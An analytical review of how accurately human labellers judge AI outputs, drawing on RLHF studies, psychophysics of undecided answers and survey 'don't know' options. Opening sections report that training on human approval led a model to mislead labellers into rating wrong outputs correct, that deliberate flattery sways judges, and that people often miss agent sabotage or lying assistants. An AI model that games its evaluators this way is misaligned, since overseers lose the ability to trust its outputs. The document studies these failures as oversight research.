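An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than chance, so something must have biased the labellers towards the wrong verdict. Training had raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. When the team trained the model on correctness instead, labellers mistook its wrong outputs for correct ones far less often.

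Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of labellers in the two reading experiments and for 90 per cent in programming, so the result isn't due to a few people who were easily misled. The programming task had only ten labellers, though, and its statistical test only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.049).

A labeller's accuracy therefore depends on where the outputs came from as well as on the labeller's ability. A developer that tests labellers on a model's outputs and then trains the model on their verdicts can't assume they will be as accurate on the trained model's outputs.

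### What labellers reward instead of correctness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what affects judgements of quality. One group of crowd workers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Labellers saw two outputs side by side but scored each separately. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less.

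The labellers may not have cared much about facts, or they may have missed the errors. A second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, suggests that missing errors was at least part of the problem. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. New groups of crowd workers then judged the outputs. For each kind of error, the researchers checked 300 examples to estimate the true rate.

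Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the output was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in outputs with complex language, but the crowd workers' estimates hardly changed.

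Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, since better answers may sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is also imperfect, because the researchers knew what they were testing and concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The prompts were also narrow, covering news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

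An attention check paired some normal outputs with outputs written for a different prompt. Labellers rated the misplaced output lower over 97 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it down for factual errors, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have rated it badly in every respect. A pairwise verdict gives labellers even less opportunity to separate factual accuracy from their general impression.

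The same thing could happen with flattery. If the user in the warfarin example had written that ibuprofen is harmless because it needs no prescription, she might have been more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with her. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed but flattering answers. They also note that, in the part of the study with human judges, the researchers had explicitly instructed the model to deceive. That part therefore shows that deliberate flattery can mislead people, but not how often people approve ordinary outputs because they flatter.

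Wen and colleagues cite two earlier results on length. In Kabir and colleagues (2023), people approved wordy but flawed answers to programming questions. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score well on a reward model based on Stack Exchange votes and got longer, worse answers. Both results fit the finding that length was the most common factor when labellers disagreed. A preference for detail will still lead labellers to the right choice on many questions, and neither result implies that longer answers are usually worse.

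### When labellers expect the AI to be right

Labellers also have expectations about the system they are judging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. This seemed to show that non-experts could question a model and catch its mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and proposes a simpler explanation.

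On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model tended to do worse. Those who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who ended up wrong, and people who sent none did best. Each extra message was associated with a 7 per cent fall in the odds of being right. Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If the person and the model are right on different questions, this approach can be more accurate than either alone, even if the person never catches an error.

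Hard questions may also just take longer to discuss, and the transcripts can't rule that out. The pattern was absent from a reading task in which nobody could have known the answers beforehand, but that is consistent with both explanations. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the participants were in effect abstaining on what they didn't know and deferring to the model. That requires some awareness of their own ignorance, but it doesn't protect them when the model is wrong on those questions.

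The team then ran two experiments of its own. In the preliminary one, 192 people each discussed four difficult two-answer questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69 per cent of the time. A group that had first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73 per cent, which was not reliably different from the model alone. This group's task was the closest to a pairwise comparison, and in an exploratory analysis the group did better on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers may therefore help non-experts resist a wrong answer, although it didn't make them more accurate than the model overall.

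For the main experiment, the team hired 106 freelancers through Upwork for 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. On each question, labellers gave a probability for each possible answer, then gave new probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, before giving their final probabilities. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

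Labellers who saw the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and those who didn't were right 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so someone who did no research and always accepted its answer would have done slightly better than the average labeller.

Labellers became more confident in the AI's answer after researching the question, even when that answer was wrong. Many said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. For the questions the AI got wrong, specialists judged only 39 per cent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so a labeller could follow several and still find no contradiction.

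Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Part of the rise may be sensible, because someone who looks for an error and finds none has some reason to trust the answer more, though only a little if the search was unlikely to find one. Someone who just wants an answer can also reasonably trust a system that is right three-quarters of the time. But such trust is a serious problem for a developer, because a labeller who defers to the AI adds no information about which of its answers are wrong.

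### Accuracy across tasks

Two studies involving Rishub Jain used larger samples and more recent outputs. One of them, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), asked 475 crowd workers whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate. The workers, who could search online, judged 1,918 sentences, with an average of 5.5 verdicts on each. They were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7 per cent.

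If five labellers each independently had a 75.1 per cent chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual majority improved on individual labellers by just over a third of that amount. Either some sentences were much harder than others or labellers tended to make the same errors, and the overall figures are compatible with both.

On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, the majority of labellers was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Using the labellers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

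That advantage nearly disappeared in a later study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, which collected answers from 420 crowd workers between November 2025 and February 2026. The workers came from a pool of experienced "fact checkers" and could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. On most tasks, they answered questions themselves instead of judging an AI's answer. On the last three tasks in the table, they read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

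| Task | One person | Majority of three | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about a long text | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert-level academic questions | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting a manipulative tutor | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting sabotage by an agent | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
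| Spotting an assistant that lies | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All tasks | 43.5% | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The figures for the first five tasks indicate how often an ordinary crowd worker knows enough, or can find out enough, to check an answer independently. On graduate-level science, that was well under half the time. The figures aren't accuracy rates for labelling, because many of the questions had more than two options or were open-ended, so guessing would score well below 50 per cent, and because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

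The sabotage task is closer to labelling, and its result is worse than it looks. Of the 106 records in the full set, 71 contained sabotage, so calling every record suspicious would have been right about 67 per cent of the time. It was also the only task on which the majority did worse than individuals, as one would expect if most people miss the same things. However, the test had only 64 records, and the difference amounts to about one of them.

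Xu and colleagues also tried something close to a pairwise comparison. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, a further 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. They were right 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for people who had no help. The model had answered only 46 of the 122 questions correctly, but these accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, with people's accuracy on them rising from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. On the questions the model had got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, which could be chance. People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77 per cent of the time when its answer was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to favour whichever suggestion came first.

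Participants in this experiment could reject both suggestions, whereas a labeller in a forced choice must pick one. But the experiment used a much newer model than Hosking and colleagues did, and short, plausible explanations still swayed people. The experiment doesn't isolate assertiveness, so it neither replicates nor refutes their result.

### Confidence in wrong verdicts

Abstention raises accuracy only if labellers can tell their right judgements from their wrong ones, an ability psychologists call monitoring. Suppose a labeller judges 100 items and gets 75 right. If she instead skips 20 at random, her coverage (the share of items she judges) falls to 80 per cent, and she is still right on about 75 per cent of the rest. If she would have got 12 of the 20 skipped items wrong, she is right on 67 of the remaining 80, so her selective accuracy (her accuracy on the items she judges) is about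 84 per cent.

Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment comes closest to measuring this directly. Before talking to the model, participants were right 55 per cent of the time. Excluding the questions on which they said they were just guessing raised their accuracy to 60 per cent, so they were still wrong on two in five of the questions they thought they knew something about.

In the main experiment, labellers also showed some sensitivity to error: their odds in favour of the AI's answer rose by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. Since confidence rose in both cases, letting labellers abstain only when they became less sure would have caught few of the wrong answers. One labeller who couldn't work out a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A "cannot tell" button would have let her record that she didn't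 know.

Wen and colleagues report that training made labellers more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, labellers reported 100 per cent confidence for more wrong outputs after training. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75 per cent confidence.

The researchers advise caution with these figures, partly because the programming task rewarded students for claiming certainty. A certain verdict earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a 75 per cent verdict earned $4 or $2, and choosing 50 per cent earned $2. Even a student who was purely guessing could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from choosing 75 per cent and $2 from choosing 50 per cent. Students who chose 75 per cent were therefore giving up expected earnings, which suggests that their doubts were real. On the reading task, pay didn't depend on confidence, so the rise in wrong verdicts at 100 per cent is harder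 to attribute to incentives.

Xu and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each question, they averaged the confidence of those who had voted with the majority. They assessed these averages with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The averages scored 0.253, or 0.222 after correcting for general overconfidence or underconfidence, so the ratings did contain some information about who was right.

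Much of that information may just reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Ignoring confidence and predicting every answer from the majority's accuracy on that task, as given in the table, gives a score of about 0.206. This forecast has an advantage because it uses results from the same questions, but the advantage is too small to explain the difference. A developer would have learned more about whether a verdict was right from knowing the type of question than from asking people how sure they were.

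Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which covers ratings of research instead of AI outputs. On a five-point scale, experts' average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a gap that could be due to chance with 384 ratings. Junior raters averaged 3.58 and 3.40. With 2,530 ratings, that gap is probably real, but it is far too small to identify individual mistakes. Experts who knew a topic well were no more likely to be right about it.

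Two of the studies can't settle this because of how they recorded answers. Hosking and colleagues' labellers answered yes or no for each kind of error, which doesn't capture how sure they were. Jain and colleagues offered a "Can't confidently assess" button, but asked labellers to avoid it and scored it as a wrong answer, so their accuracy figure of 75.1 per cent doesn't separate mistakes from abstentions. If labellers had pressed the button on, say, 5 per cent of sentences, their selective accuracy, which excludes those sentences, would have been 79 per cent.

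### Time, practice and recruitment

These experiments may understate what labellers can do because they test hurried, unpractised people. This objection is strong for Wen and colleagues' reading task. The right answers came from three to five readers who had the same text and no time limit, whereas labellers used their full three minutes. The task required no specialist knowledge, so the labellers were non-experts only because they didn't have time to read.

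Extra time seems to help less when labellers lack the necessary knowledge. Recchia and colleagues' labellers had done a short version of the task beforehand and had about 20 minutes for each question, yet did no better than the AI whose answers they were checking. Some were explicitly allowed to take longer, but few did. Seeing the AI's answer first may partly explain their poor results, but ten other people who researched the questions without seeing it also averaged 73 per cent.

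Jain and colleagues found that labellers improved with practice over successive rounds. Eventually they were good enough that search results and quotations, which had helped at first, no longer did, and seeing the AI's own judgement made them worse. Results from a single session may therefore underestimate how often a long-serving contractor is right.

Accuracy can also depend on who is recruited. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who spoke English natively were right 69.0 per cent of the time, and those who also claimed expertise in English did no better, at 68.5 per cent. Local students who spoke English as a second language scored 80.8 per cent. The task didn't involve judging AI outputs, and the students may have had more training in linguistics as well as more motivation. Still, the 12-point gap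 on the same sentences suggests that one crowd's score may not be the limit of what non-experts can do, and the two crowd scores suggest that people's own descriptions of their expertise are a poor guide to their accuracy.

Real labelling is often hurried. Google's contractors have reported limits of three and fifteen minutes, and Wen and colleagues suggest that people who give feedback on public sites may spend about a minute. Xu and colleagues' participants completed an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each, although the guideline was up to ten.

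Accuracy also varies widely from person to person. Of the ten people who researched Recchia and colleagues' questions without AI help, two were right 90 and 88 per cent of the time, better than any of the 106 labellers in the main experiment. Another two scored 50 and 58 per cent, close to chance. All ten had the same questions and internet access, and the researchers could tell who was more accurate only because they already had the answers.

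## Undecided judgements in perception experiments

Psychologists have argued since the 1850s about what people should answer when they cannot tell which of two weights is heavier. This question is part of psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities such as weight or brightness relate to what people perceive. Psychophysics experiments are simpler than judging AI outputs because the researcher knows the right answer, controls the size of the difference, and can repeat a comparison hundreds of times with the same observer. Researchers can therefore study what information an undecided answer contains and what happens when the observer has to choose anyway.

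### Fechner's third answer

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, began his experiments with lifted weights in 1855 and at first required a choice between "heavier" and "lighter" on every trial. According to *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019), he later discarded all of those results and allowed a third answer, undecided, because he had become convinced of its "much greater advantages". Hegelmaier had already allowed undecided answers in an 1852 study of line lengths, and Fechner credited him.

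Fechner still wanted to count right and wrong answers, so he scored each undecided answer as half right and half wrong. An observer with 60 right, 20 undecided and 20 wrong answers would score 70 out of 100. An observer who was never undecided and got 70 right would also score 70, so the score doesn't show how often an observer was undecided.

Fechner's third answer also covered both "these seem equal" and "I cannot tell". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana call the debate over whether these are the same "sterile". That is probably true when comparing two weights, but not when comparing the two warfarin answers.

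Cattell and Fullerton, however, advised against allowing "doubtful" as a third answer in *The Psychophysics of Movement* (1892), which summarised more than 20,000 judgements. They preferred to make observers choose and then record their confidence. They had found that observers were right more often than wrong even with little or no confidence.

They had also found that confidence was a poor guide to who was good at the task. When nine observers compared weights of about 100 grams, the difference that each could identify three-quarters of the time ranged from 5 to 8.2 grams. Their confidence also varied greatly, but it didn't correspond to this ability. The same was true of lights. For any one observer, though, confidence in judging lights corresponded fairly well to accuracy. If confidence determines when people abstain, a person's abstentions may help identify which of her answers to trust,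 but comparing two people's abstention rates may reveal little about who is better at the task.

### Guesses that beat chance

In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in October 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested whether people can judge differences they don't notice, or whether there is a threshold below which a difference cannot affect judgement at all. If there were a threshold, observers who had to choose would be right half the time below it. If mistakes came instead from many small random disturbances between the skin and the brain, observers would be right more than half the time however small the difference was.

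The two men took turns as observer. A modified post-office scale pressed on the observer's fingertip, while a screen hid the operator. The operator either added a small weight to a kilogram on the scale and then removed it, or removed a small weight already in place and then put it back. The colour of a shuffled playing card determined the order. The observer said which order he had felt and rated his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant that he had no preference and it seemed "nonsensical to answer at all".

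| Observer and small weights | Answers at zero confidence | Right at zero confidence | Right at higher confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce; 15, 30 and 60 g | 63% | 62% | 85% | 70% |
| Jastrow; 15, 30 and 60 g | 57% | 70% | 87% | 77% |
| Jastrow; 5, 10 and 20 g | 93% | 67% | 86% | 68% |

Peirce gave 706 answers at zero confidence and got 270 wrong. Random guessing would have produced about 353 errors, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

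If Peirce and Jastrow had abstained whenever they had no confidence, their selective accuracy would have been 85 to 87 per cent, so they could tell their better judgements from their worse ones. But coverage would have fallen to 37 per cent for Peirce and to 43 and 7 per cent for Jastrow, and the discarded answers would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The experiment had only two observers, and both knew what it was testing. Each set of 25 trials had 12 of one order and 13 of the other. Peirce and Jastrow reported that Jastrow, in his later sessions, had unconsciously kept count of the orders and used the count to answer. That could have improved some of his guesses, but they didn't report the same habit in Peirce.

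In Peirce and Jastrow's experiments, average confidence rose roughly in proportion to the log odds of being right. If the relationship were exact, judgements made with zero confidence would be right 50 per cent of the time, but they were right much more often. Peirce and Jastrow explained that an observer often overlooked a faint feeling of difference, even while attending to it, and marked his confidence as zero.

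### Why forced choice took over

The third answer remained common until signal detection theory displaced it in the twentieth century. In this theory, the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, and observers answer by comparing their impression with a criterion. When asked whether they heard a faint tone, a cautious listener will say "yes" less often than an eager one with equally good hearing. Hanover College explains in its teaching material that participants can make themselves look more or less sensitive without the experimenter knowing.

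Forced-choice experiments avoid this problem by playing the tone in one of two intervals and asking the listener which one contained it. She compares the two impressions, so she doesn't need to decide how strong an impression must be to count as a tone, and she can no longer improve her score by always claiming to hear one.

Strictly speaking, an observer in this theory is never undecided, because the difference between two impressions can take any value and so is practically never zero. When she is told to guess, she only has to report which side the difference favours.

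Peirce and Jastrow's results fit this account well. Suppose an observer always reports the side favoured by a noisy difference, and gives zero confidence whenever that difference is close to zero. If we set the average difference and the width of the zero-confidence range to match the table's overall accuracy and share of zero-confidence answers, the theory predicts that 38, 33 and 34 per cent of the zero-confidence answers will be wrong. The observed figures were 38, 30 and 33 per cent, whereas random guessing would have given about 50 per cent each time. The check is rough, because it treats the three weights in each series as one.

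García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana object that researchers who use forced choice routinely tell observers to guess when undecided, although the researchers' own theory implies that observers are never undecided. They also point out that observers asked whether two stimuli are the same or different sometimes answer "same", which nobody would do if any difference counted as different. In one control experiment they cite, by Schneider and Komlos, observers learned which question to answer only after the stimuli had gone.

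This is good evidence that people can treat a range of small differences as no difference. It is weaker evidence that they do so when they must choose, because an observer could hear the question, pick a rule that suits it, and then apply that rule to the impression she remembers.

Two studies from 2012 provide more direct evidence. Capstick asked people which of two events came first. When they were unsure, they had to give one answer in one version of the experiment and the opposite answer in the other. The two instructions shifted the estimated moment at which the events seemed simultaneous in opposite directions. Morgan and colleagues found the same effect when people judged whether a mark was to the left or right of a line's midpoint. The observers must have been able to recognise when they were unsure, or the instructions would have made no difference.

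### The indecision model

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana keep the noisy difference from signal detection theory but replace the single boundary with two. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, start from the impressions that the two items make. The first produces an impression S₁ and the second an impression S₂. Each varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a variance of 1. The observer answers according to the difference

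D = S₂ − S₁

The variances add, so D has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Its mean, m, is positive when the second item is stronger and negative when the first is stronger.

The observer answers "first" if D is below a lower boundary δ₁, "second" if it is above an upper boundary δ₂, and is undecided if it falls between them. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the three probabilities are

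P(first) = Φ((δ₁ − m)/√2)

P(undecided) = Φ((δ₂ − m)/√2) − Φ((δ₁ − m)/√2)

P(second) = 1 − Φ((δ₂ − m)/√2)

The undecided zone is the range between the boundaries, and it doesn't have to be centred on zero. With boundaries at −1.5 and 0.5, for example, an observer would need stronger evidence to answer "first" than to answer "second". The full model also allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key.

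Suppose the second item is stronger, with m = 1, and the boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5. Then

P(wrong) = Φ(−1.5/1.41) = Φ(−1.06) = 0.14

P(undecided) = Φ(−0.35) − Φ(−1.06) = 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22

P(right) = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

The observer is right 64 per cent of the time, undecided 22 per cent and wrong 14 per cent. If the first item is stronger, m is −1 and the three percentages stay the same.

Suppose the researcher removes the third answer, and the observer guesses "first" on 80 per cent of the trials where she is undecided. Her measured accuracy then depends on the order of the items, even though she perceives them equally well in either order. Before rounding, she is right without guessing on 63.8 per cent of trials and undecided on 21.7 per cent. If the stronger item comes first, 80 per cent of her guesses are right, and her measured accuracy is 63.8 + 0.80 × 21.7, or 81 per cent. If it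 comes second, 20 per cent of her guesses are right, and her measured accuracy is 63.8 + 0.20 × 21.7, or 68 per cent.

The 13-point gap is the undecided share multiplied by the difference between 80 and 20 per cent, so a guessing habit has most effect on the pairs observers find hardest. Showing each pair equally often in both orders brings average accuracy to 75 per cent but doesn't correct the verdict on a pair judged only once. Many AI preference datasets contain only a few verdicts per pair, so the order in which labellers saw the outputs could easily affect the recorded winner.

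Order effects have appeared in this research from the beginning. Fechner found that the order in which people lifted two weights changed his results, and that the size of the effect varied from session to session. In Cattell and Fullerton's experiments, nearly all the observers judged the second weight relatively heavier. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2011) reanalysed published data and found strong, widespread order effects in forced choice.

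Biased guessing and a single boundary slightly off zero could both produce these forced-choice results. An observer with a single boundary is never undecided. If her average perceived difference were 0.96 instead of 1, and she answered "second" only when D was above 0.29, she would be right 81 per cent of the time when the stronger item came first and 68 per cent when it came second, the same as the observer who guessed on more than a fifth of trials. The 2011 paper reports that both models fit real forced-choice data equally well but give different estimates of how well people perceive. A three-response format can help to distinguish the two models because it records undecided answers separately.

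### Comparing the formats

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) tested how much the response format matters by simulating observers whose perception and boundaries they knew, then trying to recover these characteristics from the observers' answers. They compared the three-response format with forced choice and with a format that allows only "same" or "different". Each of the 2,000 simulated observers judged 11 sizes of difference, with 40 trials for each size in each order.

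For the same number of trials, the three-response format gave the most accurate estimates and forced choice gave the least accurate. Forced choice was especially poor at recovering the boundaries, as the example of the two observers suggests. The same–different format was in between; it loses the direction of each judgement but doesn't mix judgements with guesses. Adding slips made every format less accurate but didn't change these trends.

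These simulations don't show that real observers behave like the simulated ones. The researchers assumed their model was correct, including the premise that forced guesses contain no information about which item is stronger. They also assumed wide undecided zones, with the lower boundary between −4 and −2 and the upper between 2 and 4. By their formula, observers with such zones would be undecided on at least 84 per cent of identical pairs. With narrower zones, or with guesses as good as Peirce's, forced choice would probably have done better.

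The paper also applies the model to seven sets of published data, each with two to four observers. In a test of detecting faint patterns, observers who were allowed to be undecided rarely gave wrong answers. They were mostly undecided about the faintest patterns, and correct answers gradually replaced undecided ones as the patterns became clearer. One observer's boundaries were off-centre in one direction, another's in the opposite direction, and a third's were centred, differences that pooling their data would have hidden.

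In the most useful case, the same two observers compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines in both formats. Earlier research had established that a line's orientation affects how long it looks. The researchers fitted a model to the data on the false assumption that orientation has no effect. The model fitted the three-response data very poorly, which ruled the assumption out. With the forced-choice data, the false assumption fitted about as well as the true one, as long as the model allowed for undecided observers with biased guesses. Someone who didn't already know about the illusion could have established it from the forced-choice data only by first assuming that the observers were never undecided.

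Two observers are very few, and the same researchers developed the model, wrote the software and chose the examples. The example shows that forced choice can leave a basic question open, but not how often this happens in practice.

In *The bisection point across variants of the task*, García-Pérez and Peli (2014) had the same observers judge whether a mark was left or right of a line's midpoint, make that judgement again with "midpoint" as a third option, and compare two marked lines with "I can't tell" as the third option. The estimated midpoints were least dependable when observers could choose only "left" or "right". Adding "midpoint" removed the effect of biased guessing, but not the effect of an off-centre undecided zone, which looks the same as a real distortion of perception.

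Only the comparison of two lines with a third option could separate all three. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's *Shifts of the psychometric function* had reached the same conclusion from theory. The comparison can do this because swapping the two items changes which one a position preference favours, but not which one a real difference favours. This suggests that a "cannot tell" button would be more informative in labelling if at least some pairs appeared in both orders.

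### Boundaries that move

The main argument against a third answer is that people differ in when they use it. One observer may answer as soon as she has a slight feeling about a pair, while another waits until she is nearly certain. In the worked case, with m = 1, changing only the width of the undecided zone gives these results:

| Boundaries | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score with undecided answers split evenly |
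|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 76% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 76% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 64% | 22% | 14% | 82% | 75% |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 86% | 71% |
| −2 and 2 | 24% | 74% | 2% | 93% | 61% |

The observers in all the rows perceive the difference equally well. The most cautious one scores best on selective accuracy and worst on Fechner's method of splitting undecided answers. She would seem to perceive the difference very well if judged by her 2 per cent error rate, but hardly at all if judged by her abstention rate alone.

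The boundaries can also move for one person. In Peirce and Jastrow's experiment, the share of Jastrow's answers given at zero confidence rose from 57 to 93 per cent when the small weights changed from 15, 30 and 60 grams to 5, 10 and 20. Some rise was to be expected because the comparisons were harder, but his accuracy, after allowing for the smaller differences, had improved with practice. By the same rough calculation as before, an unchanged zone would have produced about 64 per cent, so the zone must have roughly doubled in width.

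Peirce and Jastrow's explanation was that Jastrow no longer had the clear sensation of a 60-gram difference fresh in his memory. If labellers respond the same way, someone who moves from a batch with many easy pairs to one with only close pairs may abstain much more often, even though she knows as much as before.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana propose measuring the boundaries along with perception. In the last row of the table, 24 per cent right corresponds to −0.71 on a standard bell curve and 2 per cent wrong corresponds to −2.12. Half the distance between them is 0.71, and multiplying that by 1.41 gives 1.0, the average difference we started with. The same steps give 1.0 for every other row, apart from rounding. An analyst can therefore separate ability from caution if the boundaries are centred and stable, the right answers are known, and there are enough trials. Perception experiments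 often meet these conditions, but most preference data doesn't, because the right answers are unknown and few labellers judge hundreds of comparable pairs.

Forced choice removes the effect of caution only if people use their faint impressions when they have to choose. Under forced choice, an observer with boundaries at −2 and 2 who guesses at random when undecided will score 61 per cent. Someone with the same perception who uses every faint impression will score 76 per cent.

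Peirce and Jastrow evidently did use faint impressions, but in Capstick's and Morgan's studies, an instruction changed how observers answered when unsure. These findings are compatible if people can use a faint impression when they try and ignore it when told to follow another rule. How much information forced guesses contain may therefore depend on effort and instructions, which also affect "undecided" answers.

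Cattell and Fullerton preferred a forced choice followed by a confidence rating, which avoids having to pick between the formats. This method keeps the information in faint impressions and records when the observer thought she was guessing. An analyst can later treat the zero-confidence answers as undecided or give them less weight. The boundary for "zero confidence" can still move, as Jastrow's ratings show, and each comparison takes the observer slightly longer.

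### Letting people decline

*Adaptive threshold estimation with unforced-choice tasks* (Kaernbach, 2001) describes one attempt to adapt forced choice for people who find guessing difficult or unreasonable. In an adaptive test, the difficulty of the next comparison depends on the observer's last few answers. In ordinary forced choice, a lucky guess looks like a correct perception and can make the next comparison harder than it should be. Letting the observer decline instead of guessing reduces the number of lucky guesses that affect the test.

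*The N-Alternative Optional Choice Experiment* (Backus, Blaha and Czuba, 2025) describes how eye-clinic patients who see nothing at low light levels often object to naming a location and ask, "why do I have to guess?" In an optional-choice test, a light may appear in any of N places, and the patient either names one or declines.

Their theory treats two standard tests as special cases. If there is only one possible place, naming it means "yes, I saw it" and declining means "no". If there are several places and the patient needs almost no evidence before answering, she never declines, and the test becomes an ordinary forced choice. Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating on each trial.

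The indecision model and Backus and colleagues' theory differ on what happens when an undecided observer is forced to choose. In the indecision model, she guesses at random, perhaps with a bias, so her extra answers add only noise. In Backus and colleagues' theory, she applies a lower standard of evidence, so her extra answers are less accurate than her others but can still be better than chance. Peirce and Jastrow's results support this theory, at least for observers who are trying hard. If labellers' forced verdicts contain information, removing the option to abstain gives a developer more data of lower quality. If they don't, it only adds random answers that are recorded as preferences.

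### Two identical items

Comparing identical items is a useful test of any response format, because no answer that names a winner can be based on a real difference. In the indecision model, the average difference m is then zero. With boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5,

P(first) = Φ(−0.5/1.41) = 0.36

P(undecided) = 0.28

P(second) = 0.36

An observer who is allowed to say she cannot tell will therefore still name a winner 72 per cent of the time. Each time she does, the two items have given her slightly different impressions, and the difference has fallen outside her undecided zone, so her answer is neither careless nor dishonest. With boundaries at −2 and 2, she would name a winner only 16 per cent of the time, so the result depends heavily on how cautious she is.

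Without the option to decline, she must name a winner on every trial. If she again guesses "first" on 80 per cent of undecided trials, she will choose the first item 58 per cent of the time overall. A researcher who always presented the same brand first might conclude that people prefer it.

Food researchers use this kind of test when they give tasters two identical samples and ask which they prefer, sometimes with "no preference" as an option. The model implies that adding this option should reduce false preferences but not eliminate them. Tasters may also choose for a reason unrelated to noisy perception. Someone who is given two cups and asked which is better may reasonably assume that their contents differ, and keep looking until she finds a difference. Identical pairs can also serve as a check on labellers, but a labeller who picks a winner between two copies of the same answer may have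 done so because of noise, a guessing habit or an assumption about what the researcher wanted.

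## "Don't know" answers in survey experiments

When a survey asks whether the government should abolish a tax, any sincere answer is valid, whereas a psychologist who asks people which of two weights is heavier can check their answers with a scale. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option, because some people give opinions they don't seem to hold, and others say "don't know" when they have an opinion.

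Survey researchers study "don't know" answers mainly through split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get the same question with and without a "don't know" option. Suppose 500 people have to support or oppose a tax, while another 500 may also say "don't know", and 100 of them do. Since the versions were assigned at random, the option probably changed the answers of about 100 people. The counts don't show how those people would have answered without it.

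People who choose "don't know" when a survey offers it may have no opinion, and would otherwise have picked a side at random or to satisfy the interviewer. The option then keeps non-attitudes out of the results. But they may instead have an opinion that takes some effort to work out, in which case the option encourages satisficing by sparing them that effort, and the researcher loses real opinions. Both accounts predict more "don't know" answers when the option is offered, especially from people who know little about the subject, so researchers need other evidence to tell the accounts apart.

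| What researchers can compare | If the option removes non-attitudes | If the option invites satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people repeat their answer when asked again | More often with the option | No difference |
| The balance between support and opposition | Further from 50–50 with the option | No difference |
| Use of the option late in a long survey | No increase | More use as people tire |

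### Opinions on nothing

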